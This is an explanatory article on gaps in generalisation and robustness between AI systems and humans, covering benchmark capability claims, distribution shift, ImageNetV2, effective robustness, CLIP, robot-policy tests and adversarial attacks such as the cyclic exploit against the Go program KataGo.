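# Generalisation and robustness gaps between AI systems and humans, and what they imply for capability claims

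## What is being claimed and what counts as a gap

In artificial intelligence (AI), generalisation is success on cases that a system did not encounter during training. Robustness is how little its performance falls when inputs or conditions change in ways that should not matter. AI systems have both, but unevenly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) a large batch of new results on open mathematical problems, all produced by one of its models. Seven weeks later Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind study *Humanity’s First Exam*, noted that leading models can still get the wrong answer when asked how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Their phrase "these same models" is a little imprecise, because OpenAI had not released its mathematical model when it published the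 results. The model that produced the results and the one that miscounted the mugs may be different models of the same generation.

Whether a miscounted mug refutes anything depends on what somebody had claimed for the system, and on what one means by a shortfall.

### Models, tests and people

A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The models at the centre of the dispute are large language models. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains their training in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026), an essay in The Yale Review. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the actual next word more probable. After a vast number of these steps over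 web pages, books and transcripts, the developers train the model further on conversations, following instructions and human judgements of which of several answers is best. All of this material is called the training data. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its day, which is how OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. The usual score is accuracy, the fraction of tasks a system gets right. A model is often run through a harness, which is software that feeds it the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model, so Kelly and colleagues used only tasks with a single question and a single answer to make the results reflect the model alone. A human baseline is the measured performance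 of a stated group of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

### Five claims of different strength

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do something. Five kinds are common, ranging roughly from the easiest to establish to the hardest.

The most modest claim is about a score: this model, in this harness, got this fraction of this benchmark right. Refuting it requires repeating the test under the same conditions and getting a clearly different number, or finding a mistake in the marking. A poor result on another test does not refute it. Neither does the discovery that the questions had leaked into the training data, although a leak does invalidate the inference from the score to a skill. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of very hard academic questions, says that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance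 on closed-ended questions, but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research unaided or artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI has several rival definitions, but usually means broad ability at about the human level.

Failures on other problems do not refute a claim that a system has succeeded at least once. The mathematical results support claims of this kind. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* (2026). These numbers do not give a success rate, since some of the results are progress on a problem rather than a solution. A claim of at least one success fails if the proof contains an error, an earlier source already contained the proof, or a person supplied the decisive step.

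Whether a proof is correct and how it was produced need separate checks. OpenAI has put many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. This helps check whether a proof is correct, but not how it was produced. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat any claim that a single AI agent solved a problem in one go as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

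The same logic makes claims of *inability* fragile, because a single success refutes them. When OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) in August, its researcher Noam Brown admitted that the company had tried other major problems and failed, and that it had solved none of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. He added that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* (2026). Within six weeks, the company announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, though hard to read. The effort reportedly took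 a large swarm of agents and millions of dollars of computing. The earlier lack of a solution had shown, at most, that OpenAI's systems had not solved the problem at the earlier level of spending.

Dependable success is a stronger claim than a single success. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) distinguishes solving a task once from solving it, with slight variations, every time. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k do. A claim of dependable success has to specify the tasks, the harness, the amount of computing and the failure rate. If the stated rate is zero, one failure under those conditions refutes the claim. If a company claims 99% success, one failure in a hundred attempts is expected, but five would occur only about three times in a thousand if the claim were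 true and the attempts independent. Failure under other conditions doesn't refute the claim, though a claim with very narrow conditions may be of little use to a buyer.

A claim of general ability, such as that an AI system has "PhD-level intelligence", implies that the system would also cope with tasks nobody has tested it on. A lasting failure on an ordinary kind of task counts against such a claim if the claim covers that kind of task and the test is not at fault. Supporting evidence is harder to find than it seems. Mitchell observes that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills. Exams written for people rely on this, and on the candidate not having memorised large parts of the internet. A lawyer's exam result therefore indicates many abilities that the exam doesn't test, but the same result from a model may not.

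Finally, somebody may forecast that general ability is near. A present gap can't refute a forecast, but it can make it less probable if there is reason to think the gap will close slowly. Otherwise one has to wait for the date. Mitchell recalls that Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which proved false. She also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them within five years. The current shortage of radiologists shows that the advice was bad, but only a test of both could show whether a network could read scans better than a radiologist by 2021. Vague wording also makes a forecast hard to refute. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that "we might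 be 6–12 months away" from models that do everything software engineers do. Because he said "might", almost no outcome could prove him wrong.

### Two ways to define a gap

The simplest gap is the plain difference between people and the system on the same test:

plain gap = human score − AI score

The gap is positive when people do better than models. Its size depends heavily on which questions the test includes. For Humanity's Last Exam, the developers tried every question on leading models and discarded any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). At the easy end of the difficulty range, Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Both are sensible ways to find weaknesses, but a large gap on questions chosen because models fail them is not an estimate of the gap on the questions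 people ordinarily ask.

The other definition compares losses. Give the system and the people an original test and a changed one, and see who suffers more from the change:

difference in losses = (AI original − AI changed) − (human original − human changed)

It is positive when the system loses more. The two definitions can point in opposite directions, as in this invented case.

| | Original test | Changed test | Loss |
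|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| People | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Plain gap | −15 points | −7 points | |

The system beats people on both versions, but it loses 10 points where they lose 2, so the difference in losses is 8 points. The plain gap moves by the same 8 points, from −15 to −7. A company that advertises the system as better than people at this test and a critic who calls it less robust than people are both right. The plain gap is the useful figure for deciding whether to hand over exactly this task, while the difference in losses is more useful for judging how far the system's lead will hold up once conditions drift from those of the test.

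The second measure is harder to establish, because people have to take both versions of the test. If only the system took the changed version, the human loss is a guess, even if it seems natural to assume that people would hardly notice the change. The measure also combines four percentages, each with its own chance error. If every figure in the table came from 200 independent answers, the standard error of the 8 points would be about 5, and the result could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers behind each figure, the standard error would be a little over 2, and the result would be unlikely to be due to chance.

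A drop in score can be measured in percentage points or as a share of the starting score, and the two measures can give different answers about who loses more. If a system falls from 90% to 80% while people fall from 50% to 42%, the system loses more in points (10 against 8), but people lose more as a share of their starting score (16% against 11%). Either measure is valid, but researchers have to choose one before they see the results.

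### Which people?

Both definitions need a human score, which depends on who is tested and on what task. In *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how far invented alien creatures depart from familiar features, the human baseline came from people recruited online, who scored below the worst model. Their scores are little evidence of how novelists would do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous knowledge in chemistry and biology, treats experts as often the most informative comparison. It requires reports with a human baseline to give at least the number of participants and their qualifications.

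Even after the people have been chosen, their answers can be combined into a human score in several ways. Suppose five people answer the same five questions. Each person gets a different three right, and every question is solved by at least one person. The average score and the best individual score are both 60%, but the group scores 100% if a question counts as solved when anyone gets it right. A system that answers four of the five correctly would score higher than every individual but lower than the group on that measure.

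Benchmarks differ in the level of human performance they use for comparison. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* describes a test that was meant to be easy for people, on which a panel of over 400 averaged 60%. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests skill at choosing research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. This baseline is higher than a typical expert's result, and it rises as experts are added because the best of five attempts tends to beat the best of two. Kelly and colleagues aim for tasks that a majority of people can complete, so many people may still fail them.

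A human baseline also depends on how many people were tested and under what conditions. The human figure in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a test of visual tasks, is the mean of three participants. All three scored between 94% and 98%, so they differed little, but three people cannot represent a population. *GAIN* (2026), which tests workplace decisions where a rule and a goal conflict, had seven crowdworkers judge each of 1,200 scenarios. They got the same instructions as the models, and hidden checks tested whether they were paying attention. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), people and models see the same image and question. Without such matching, a gap may reflect clearer instructions or more time for one side.

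The choice of human baseline should depend on the claim being tested. Mitchell quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that ChatGPT is "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". Testing this claim requires comparing ChatGPT with the median score from a broad sample of doctors. The best specialist would be too hard a comparison, and a crowd of volunteers would be irrelevant.

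### Five kinds of gap

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". The remark is hard to assess because "generalize" can mean so many things. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, complains that everyone who uses the term about language models means something different, and proposes treating generalisation as a matter of degree, namely how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen. That helps, but systems can also fail for reasons other than distance from their training data.

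Five kinds of gap need separate treatment:

- Accuracy can fall when the data change, because the cases a system meets later differ from those it trained on or took its test on (a distribution shift).
- An opponent who goes looking for inputs that make the system fail (adversarial inputs) can find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses.
- A system can solve a problem in one wording and fail it in another that means the same to a person.
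- It can need far more examples, attempts or computing than a person does to learn an unfamiliar task.
- And it can be unreliable, failing now and then at a task it usually gets right, when someone repeats the task or varies it slightly.

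## Accuracy that falls when the data change

Distribution shifts come in several forms. A hospital might train a program to tell malignant moles from harmless ones in photographs, then lend it to other clinics. The data from those clinics can differ from the hospital's in three ways.

The photographs themselves can change. A clinic may use phones under yellow light where the hospital used a proper camera. The right diagnosis for any given photograph stays the same, but the program now receives photographs of a kind that was rare or absent in training. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y | x), the probability that y is the right answer given input x, does not.

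The frequencies of the correct answers can also change, which statisticians call label shift. Suppose half the moles in the training photographs were malignant, and the program catches 90% of malignant moles and clears 90% of harmless ones. A screening clinic then sends it 1,000 photographs, only 10 of which show a malignant mole. The program will flag 9 of those 10, but it will also flag 99 of the 990 harmless moles. Only 9 of its 108 alarms (8%) are right, compared with 90% on the balanced training data. Its accuracy is 90% in both places, so reporting only accuracy would hide the change.

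Finally, the relation between photograph and diagnosis can change (concept shift). If dermatologists revise their criteria for malignancy, the correct diagnosis for the same photograph may be different. A doctor who had not heard of the revision would make the same mistakes as the program, so such failures are poor evidence of a gap between machines and people.

### Shortcuts

In 2018 Akhila Narla and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a skin-cancer classifier was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Dermatologists often lay a ruler next to a lesion that worries them, so rulers appeared more often with malignant lesions in the training images. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a cue that predicts the answer in training but not elsewhere.

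Shortcuts arise because training adjusts a program's parameters in whatever direction reduces its errors. A ruler is easy to detect, and nothing in the procedure marks it as irrelevant. If half the photographs in a training set showed malignant moles, and rulers appeared in 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, a program that looked only for rulers would be right 85% of the time. At a clinic that puts a ruler in every photograph, the same program would call every mole malignant, and it would be right only half the time if half the moles were malignant.

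Testing on more photographs from the original hospital would not expose the fault, because the ruler works as a cue in those too. Testers have to crop the rulers out or collect photographs somewhere else.

### The ImageNet test, rebuilt

Researchers eventually collected new test images for ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 categories that was for years the main benchmark for image recognition. By some measures, models had outperformed people on it. But developers had spent most of a decade tuning their models against the same test images, and nobody knew how much of the progress would hold on new images.

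Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They took candidate photographs from Flickr, the original source, and from a similar period. They showed these in grids of 48 to paid online workers, who ticked the ones that belonged to a given category. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The team drew ten images per category so that the selection frequencies matched those of the old test, and removed any wrong labels by hand. The resulting set of 10,000 images is known as ImageNetV2.

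Every image classifier tested did worse on newly collected ImageNet test images than on the original test set, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories, models lost between 3 and 15 points.

Chance can't explain losses of this size, since the margin of error on 10,000 images is about one point. Excessive tuning to the old test is a more natural suspect. If it were to blame, one would expect the newest models, which had the longest history of tuning behind them, to gain least on the new images. But the accuracies lay close to a straight line:

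new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still account for a similar drop in every model's accuracy, which would not show up in this pattern. They favour the explanation that the new images were slightly harder, and they tested it by drawing two more sets of images from the same pool.

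| How the team chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Ticked by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ticked most often | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels, yet accuracy differs between them by about 14 points, roughly as much as it varies among all the convolutional networks (the standard design of the day) that followed AlexNet, the first famous one. The loss is real, but its size depends a lot on how the team picked the pictures.

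*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a small error in how the new test's images had been matched to the old test's. The paper compares the error to flipping two-headed and fair coins ten times each, then keeping only the fair coins that land heads every time. The two kinds of coin now have identical records, but the fair coins will land heads only about half the time when flipped again. Ten workers' judgements similarly give a noisy measure of how recognisable an image is. Flickr photographs are on average less recognisable than images that had already passed ImageNet's filter, so a high score for a Flickr photograph is more often due to chance. When 40 new workers judged each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old test and 80.7% for the new one. After correcting for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the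 original 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Some of the answers marked wrong were also correct. ImageNet accepts only one answer per picture, but a photograph of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a screen, each with its own category. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two or more valid labels for nearly 48% of the ImageNetV2 images. According to *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), such pictures are more common in the new set than in the old and cause a substantial part of the drop. However, one shouldn't subtract this part from the 3.6 points, because the two corrections probably overlap: fewer workers may tick a picture that contains several objects.

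### Did people lose accuracy too?

If the new test were simply harder, people would also score lower on it, so researchers needed to test people on both versions. Recht and colleagues began this comparison with CIFAR-10 and found that the new images that were hardest for models had no significant effect on average human accuracy.

The fuller experiment came in 2020 from Vaishaal Shankar, one of the team that rebuilt ImageNet, and colleagues. Trained annotators gave 40,000 images from the old and new tests every label that applied. According to *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), which follows the group's recommendations, the scoring leaves out problematic images, accepts any answer that the annotators marked as correct or unclear, and averages accuracy over categories. Five trained labellers then took the full 1,000-category test, which is demanding because a person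 has to learn to tell dozens of dog breeds apart.

The labellers scored about the same on both image sets, while every model scored lower on the new one. On the 590 object categories, people led the best model by 4 points on the old images and by 10 on the new ones. If the same model was best on both sets, its accuracy therefore fell by about 6 points more than people's did. Across all categories, the newest models had caught up with the best labeller. In 2020 it was therefore defensible to claim both that models matched trained people on ImageNet and that they were less robust.

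Five people are a small sample, and training them for the task makes them unlike ordinary viewers. But trained people were the right comparison for the claims being made at the time, because untrained viewers would have done worse than the models on dog breeds simply from not knowing the breeds.

ImageNetV2 is a mild shift because its makers tried to avoid one. In 2019 Andrei Barbu and colleagues deliberately introduced a shift in ObjectNet. They asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes, at odd angles and against varied backgrounds, for example a chair on its side or a hammer on a bed. The collection has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Recognition models lost 40 to 45 percentage points of accuracy. People easily recognise a chair on its side, but models trained on ImageNet had mostly seen chairs upright, in rooms where chairs usually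 stand. Some of ObjectNet's labels later came into question, but a substantial drop remained after a critic, Ali Borji, accounted for those problems.

### Effective robustness

A new method can make models more accurate on changed data without making them more robust. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) begins with two imaginary models that show the difference. Model A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the changed one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy drops by 14 points and model A's by only 5, so it would be odd to call model B the more robust of the two.

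Their solution is to ask how a model does on the changed test compared with what its original accuracy would lead one to expect. Let acc₁ be accuracy on the original test and acc₂ accuracy on the changed one. Fit a trend, β, to ordinary models that nobody designed for robustness. Then:

effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

The straight line from the rebuilt ImageNet can serve as a rough β. An ordinary model that scores 80% on the original test should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the changed test, and one that scores 90% should score 79.7%.

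| | Original test | Changed test | Expected from the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

Real models stay much closer to the trend. ResNet-152, a widely used network, scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet test and 67.0% on the new one, compared with the 66.7% expected from the trend line. Its effective robustness is therefore only 0.3 points, and its accuracy still fell by more than 11 points. An effective robustness of zero means that a model loses as much accuracy as is usual for models with the same original score. A model that scored 80% on the original test would need 11.4 points of effective robustness to score 80% on the new one.

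Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why such a trend might exist. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the cumulative normal curve converts skill minus difficulty into the chance of a right answer. If all the images become harder by the same amount, each classifier's accuracy falls by a fixed step on a scale that stretches out the region near 100%. With a step of 0.35 on that scale, a classifier falls from 60% to 46%, from 80% to 69%, or from 95% to 90%. The first two results nearly match the fitted line. Recht and colleagues present the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it affects how human and machine losses can be compared. Anyone who starts near the top loses fewer points from the same increase in difficulty, so a small human loss may partly reflect a high starting score. This can't account for Shankar's result, since some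 models that started level with the best labeller still lost accuracy where the people did not.

Taori and colleagues used the measure on 204 models in 213 test conditions. Many of the models used methods meant to make them robust, usually to artificial changes such as blur, noise or simulated snow. Robustness to these changes carried over poorly to new photographs. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several kinds of natural shift, and the gains on new collections of images were mostly a point or two. A large dataset did not guarantee even that gain, since one network trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below the trend.

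A model's effective robustness can also rise because its accuracy on the ordinary data falls. In a test with successive video frames, networks trained to withstand inputs chosen to make them fail scored on average 6.7 points above the trend. But on the difficult frames they scored on average 8.5 points lower than comparable networks without this training. Their accuracy on the ordinary frames had fallen so far that the trend predicted a low score on the difficult ones. For this reason Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change a method makes to accuracy on the changed test, and count a method as useful only if both figures are positive.

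### What CLIP changed

Results improved in 2021 when OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images from the internet with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the closest match. It can therefore classify ImageNet's photographs without training on ImageNet's labelled examples.

OpenAI compared it with ResNet-101, an ordinary network that had the same accuracy on the original test.

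| Test | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The trend gives 64.4% on ImageNetV2 for both models. ResNet-101 matches that figure, and CLIP scores 5.7 points higher. CLIP therefore avoids about half of the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2, and it avoids most of the earlier collapse on ObjectNet.

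CLIP differed from older models in several ways, any of which might have made it more robust. In 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested five: the amount of training data, its variety, the use of language in training, the use of text at test time, and the mathematical objective that pairs images with captions. In one experiment they restored the original Flickr text to a large part of ImageNet and trained models on it the way CLIP was trained. These models had language and CLIP's objective, but only ImageNet's narrow range of pictures, and they were no more robust than ordinary models. Variety in the training data explained most of CLIP's gain in robustness, which fits what Taori and colleagues had found among older models.

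A critic may object that this finding does not show that CLIP learned to cope with unfamiliar images, because training data collected from the whole internet already contain sketches and chairs at odd angles. On this view, the shift was small because the training data had grown to cover it. The objection hardly matters to somebody who wants a system to recognise chairs, but it matters a good deal for claims about general ability, which concern cases that no training data have covered. People also see chairs from many angles as they grow up, though they see far fewer than 400 million captioned pictures.

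In 2021, Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of altered images, including silhouettes, sketches, and pictures with reduced contrast or added noise. They collected about 85,000 responses from 90 participants. The best models equalled or beat the participants on most of the sets, but the participants saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, which limited them to what they could take in at a glance. Geirhos and colleagues called the models' success partial because people and models still tended to fail on different images. A model that is as accurate as people overall may therefore still fail on pictures that its users find easy.

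### Robots under changed conditions

The same pattern of high scores and large losses has appeared in robotics. A robot policy is a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many developers test their policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket, and several policies now score nearly perfectly.

In October 2026 researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and four other universities introduced *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), which changes those tasks in 42 ways. Twenty-two of the changes are in place before the robot starts, such as a moved object or a different camera position. The other 20 happen while it is working, for example when the basket moves after the arm has set off. Reviewers checked over six rounds that every altered task was still physically possible. All 17 policies lost ground, by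 an average of 32 points under the changes made beforehand and 26.5 points under those made during the task. Four of them give an idea of the range:

| Policy | Unchanged tasks | Changed beforehand | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

FastWAM beats π0.5 on the familiar tasks but loses to it on both sets of changed tasks, so here the original scores don't reliably predict even the ranking. On ImageNet, by contrast, the ranking hardly changed.

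Some of the failures look like shortcuts. When the researchers removed the target object, policies still made the grasping movements. When they moved the object, the arm went to where it usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless symbols, the arm moved almost exactly as before. The researchers caution that this does not prove the policies had memorised their movements. Most policies also coped well with reworded instructions, but that may be weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because a policy that makes little use of the instruction would cope with any wording.

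A robot policy that handles changes one at a time may fail when they are combined. π0.5 succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it would succeed about 65% of the time with both present, but it succeeded 12.5% of the time. A developer who tests each change separately could therefore badly overestimate how well a robot will perform in a kitchen where several things differ at once.

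Training on varied conditions helped, as it did with images. π0.5 received extra training on eight tasks under five types of change, with ten demonstrations per task. Its average success on other tasks under the same types of change then rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the improvement came from tests with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. With an altered camera, success reached only 20.8%.

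These figures compare each policy's performance with and without the shift, so they don't measure how much a person steering the same arm would lose. A person would probably lose very little if the basket were moved, but perhaps more if the camera image were delayed or misaligned.

### A plain difference from people

In the same month, the companies Scale AI and Elorian published a visual test that measures the opposite. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) put 522 questions about photographs and video clips to people and to 25 models. The answers are never directly visible, but people can usually infer them at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why somebody stops running after a bus. Twenty people, answering in their own words as the models did, scored 93.1%, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

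By 22 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had taken the lead on the Scale Labs leaderboard with 55.4%. Its score and the previous leader's each have a margin of error of about four points, so their order is uncertain, but those margins are too small to explain the human lead of nearly 38 points.

This is a plain gap. Humans and models took a single version of the test, so the result doesn't measure how much accuracy falls when the data change, and it doesn't establish that models are fragile. They may be worse than humans at this kind of question under familiar and unfamiliar conditions alike.

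The way the team chose the questions also favours people somewhat. The team kept only the 15% of 3,466 draft questions on which reviewers agreed unanimously, and other people are likely to get such questions right. This selection is reasonable in a test of what people find obvious, but it makes 93.1% a poor estimate of how well people read scenes in general, where they often disagree.

Models do use the pictures, since GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6% without them. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of the wrong answers to misreading something visible, such as an object's size or the direction somebody faces, 41% to missing something the scene only implied, and just 5% to faulty logic. Software that let models examine the pictures repeatedly raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.8% to 51.3% on a subset of 388 questions, and the best combination, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness, reached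 59.3%. Looking again recovered many missed details but barely reduced mistakes about depth, in which a model assumes that two things are lined up in space because they overlap in the picture.

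## Weaknesses found by an opponent

Adversarial robustness is how well a system performs on the worst input an opponent is allowed to choose. The opponent tries to make a particular model fail, testing one change after another and keeping whichever lowers the model's performance most. The photographs in ImageNetV2, by contrast, were not picked to make a particular model fail.

### Average and worst case

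Suppose a program f labels photographs, and an opponent may swap each photograph x for any picture in a set A(x) of slightly altered versions. In image research, A(x) often contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small amount. For a photograph x drawn at random:

average accuracy = probability that f is right on a random picture from A(x)

adversarial accuracy = probability that f is right on every picture in A(x)

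A photograph x counts as wrong if the program mislabels any version in A(x). Suppose there are 100 photographs with 100 allowed versions each. Program A mislabels one version of every photograph, while program B mislabels every version of one photograph and makes no other errors.

| | Average accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Program A | 99% | 0% |
| Program B | 99% | 99% |

Testing on random versions will show no difference between the two programs, but an opponent who can find the versions that program A handles badly will beat it every time.

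Weaknesses are hard to find because real sets of allowed pictures are far too large to check one by one. A published adversarial accuracy is therefore usually the accuracy against whatever attacks somebody tried, and the true figure may be lower. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised the number of steps in an attack on image classifiers from 10 to as many as 500. Classifiers trained with two earlier defences, MART and UIAT, lost accuracy sharply as the attack improved. *Position* (2025), a paper on how far formal guarantees make a model secure, describes a long cycle in which researchers publish a defence against one kind of attack, others get past it with another kind, and somebody proposes the next defence.

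A game-playing program's worst case is its lowest chance of winning against any opponent who follows the rules. Its exploitability is how much better the best possible opponent would do against it than against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for a game as large as Go, but each opponent that beats the program gives a lower bound on its exploitability.

### How an opponent beat KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself, which might be expected to make it robust because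 its opponent in every training game was trying to win.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a new network to defeat the Go program KataGo. The network started from random parameters and played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side's moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. The team did not use KataGo's parameters, but the attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies while searching ahead. An untrained network would lose every game against full-strength KataGo, so training began against an early, weaker version and moved on to later versions and deeper search as the attacker's win rate rose.

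The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and KataGo without search would pass while it was behind on points under the scoring rules it had trained with. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against this version. A person might well have passed too, because KataGo had already won under the conventions people normally use. The team therefore added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new attacker.

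This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, without the added rule, when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

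The attacker wins by getting KataGo to form a loop of stones and then capturing it. In one game that the team analysed, KataGo, playing black, estimated its chances of winning at above 90% before move 10, and a strong human would also have preferred its position. From move 20 the attacker built a small group that looked dead, meaning that KataGo could capture it whenever necessary. KataGo's stones surrounded this group and formed a closed loop, which is why the team calls the attack cyclic. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded the loop from outside. KataGo could have saved its stones with a simple move at any time before move 189, after which nothing could save them. The team's Go expert thought that somebody who had played for a few months might have found such a move. In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses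 late, often one move before the capture.

The loop seems to cause the misjudgement. Wang and colleagues broke the loop in some positions by changing a stone or two, while keeping the score, the best move and the safety of every group practically the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the original and altered positions completely differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that Go programs have trouble judging groups that form a loop, which hardly ever arise in normal play. KataGo's way of judging whether stones are safe may have worked on nearly every position in its training, as relying on the ruler did for the skin-cancer classifier.

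### The novice who beats the program that beats KataGo

The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It then played more than 2,300 games against the public on an online Go server, where it settled at about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It loses to beginners because they don't make the mistake with loops that it exploits, so it gives up most of the board and gains nothing in return. The test put it at a slight disadvantage, because its search treated human opponents as if they were KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of people would have helped much, since the attack also worked poorly against some earlier versions of KataGo.

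The novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some theorists had argued that such cycles become rare in games like Go as the players get stronger.

The attack matters more because a person can learn it and does not need a computer to find an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the ring himself with no computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo run by somebody outside the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. The same plan worked against Leela Zero, another very strong program, and other players have since used it to beat several more. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's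 website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy, though Pelrine is an expert.

### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where a ring was already forming. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a version with five months of this training, even though that version searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo. The attacker soon won 47% of 400 games using a slightly different ring, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

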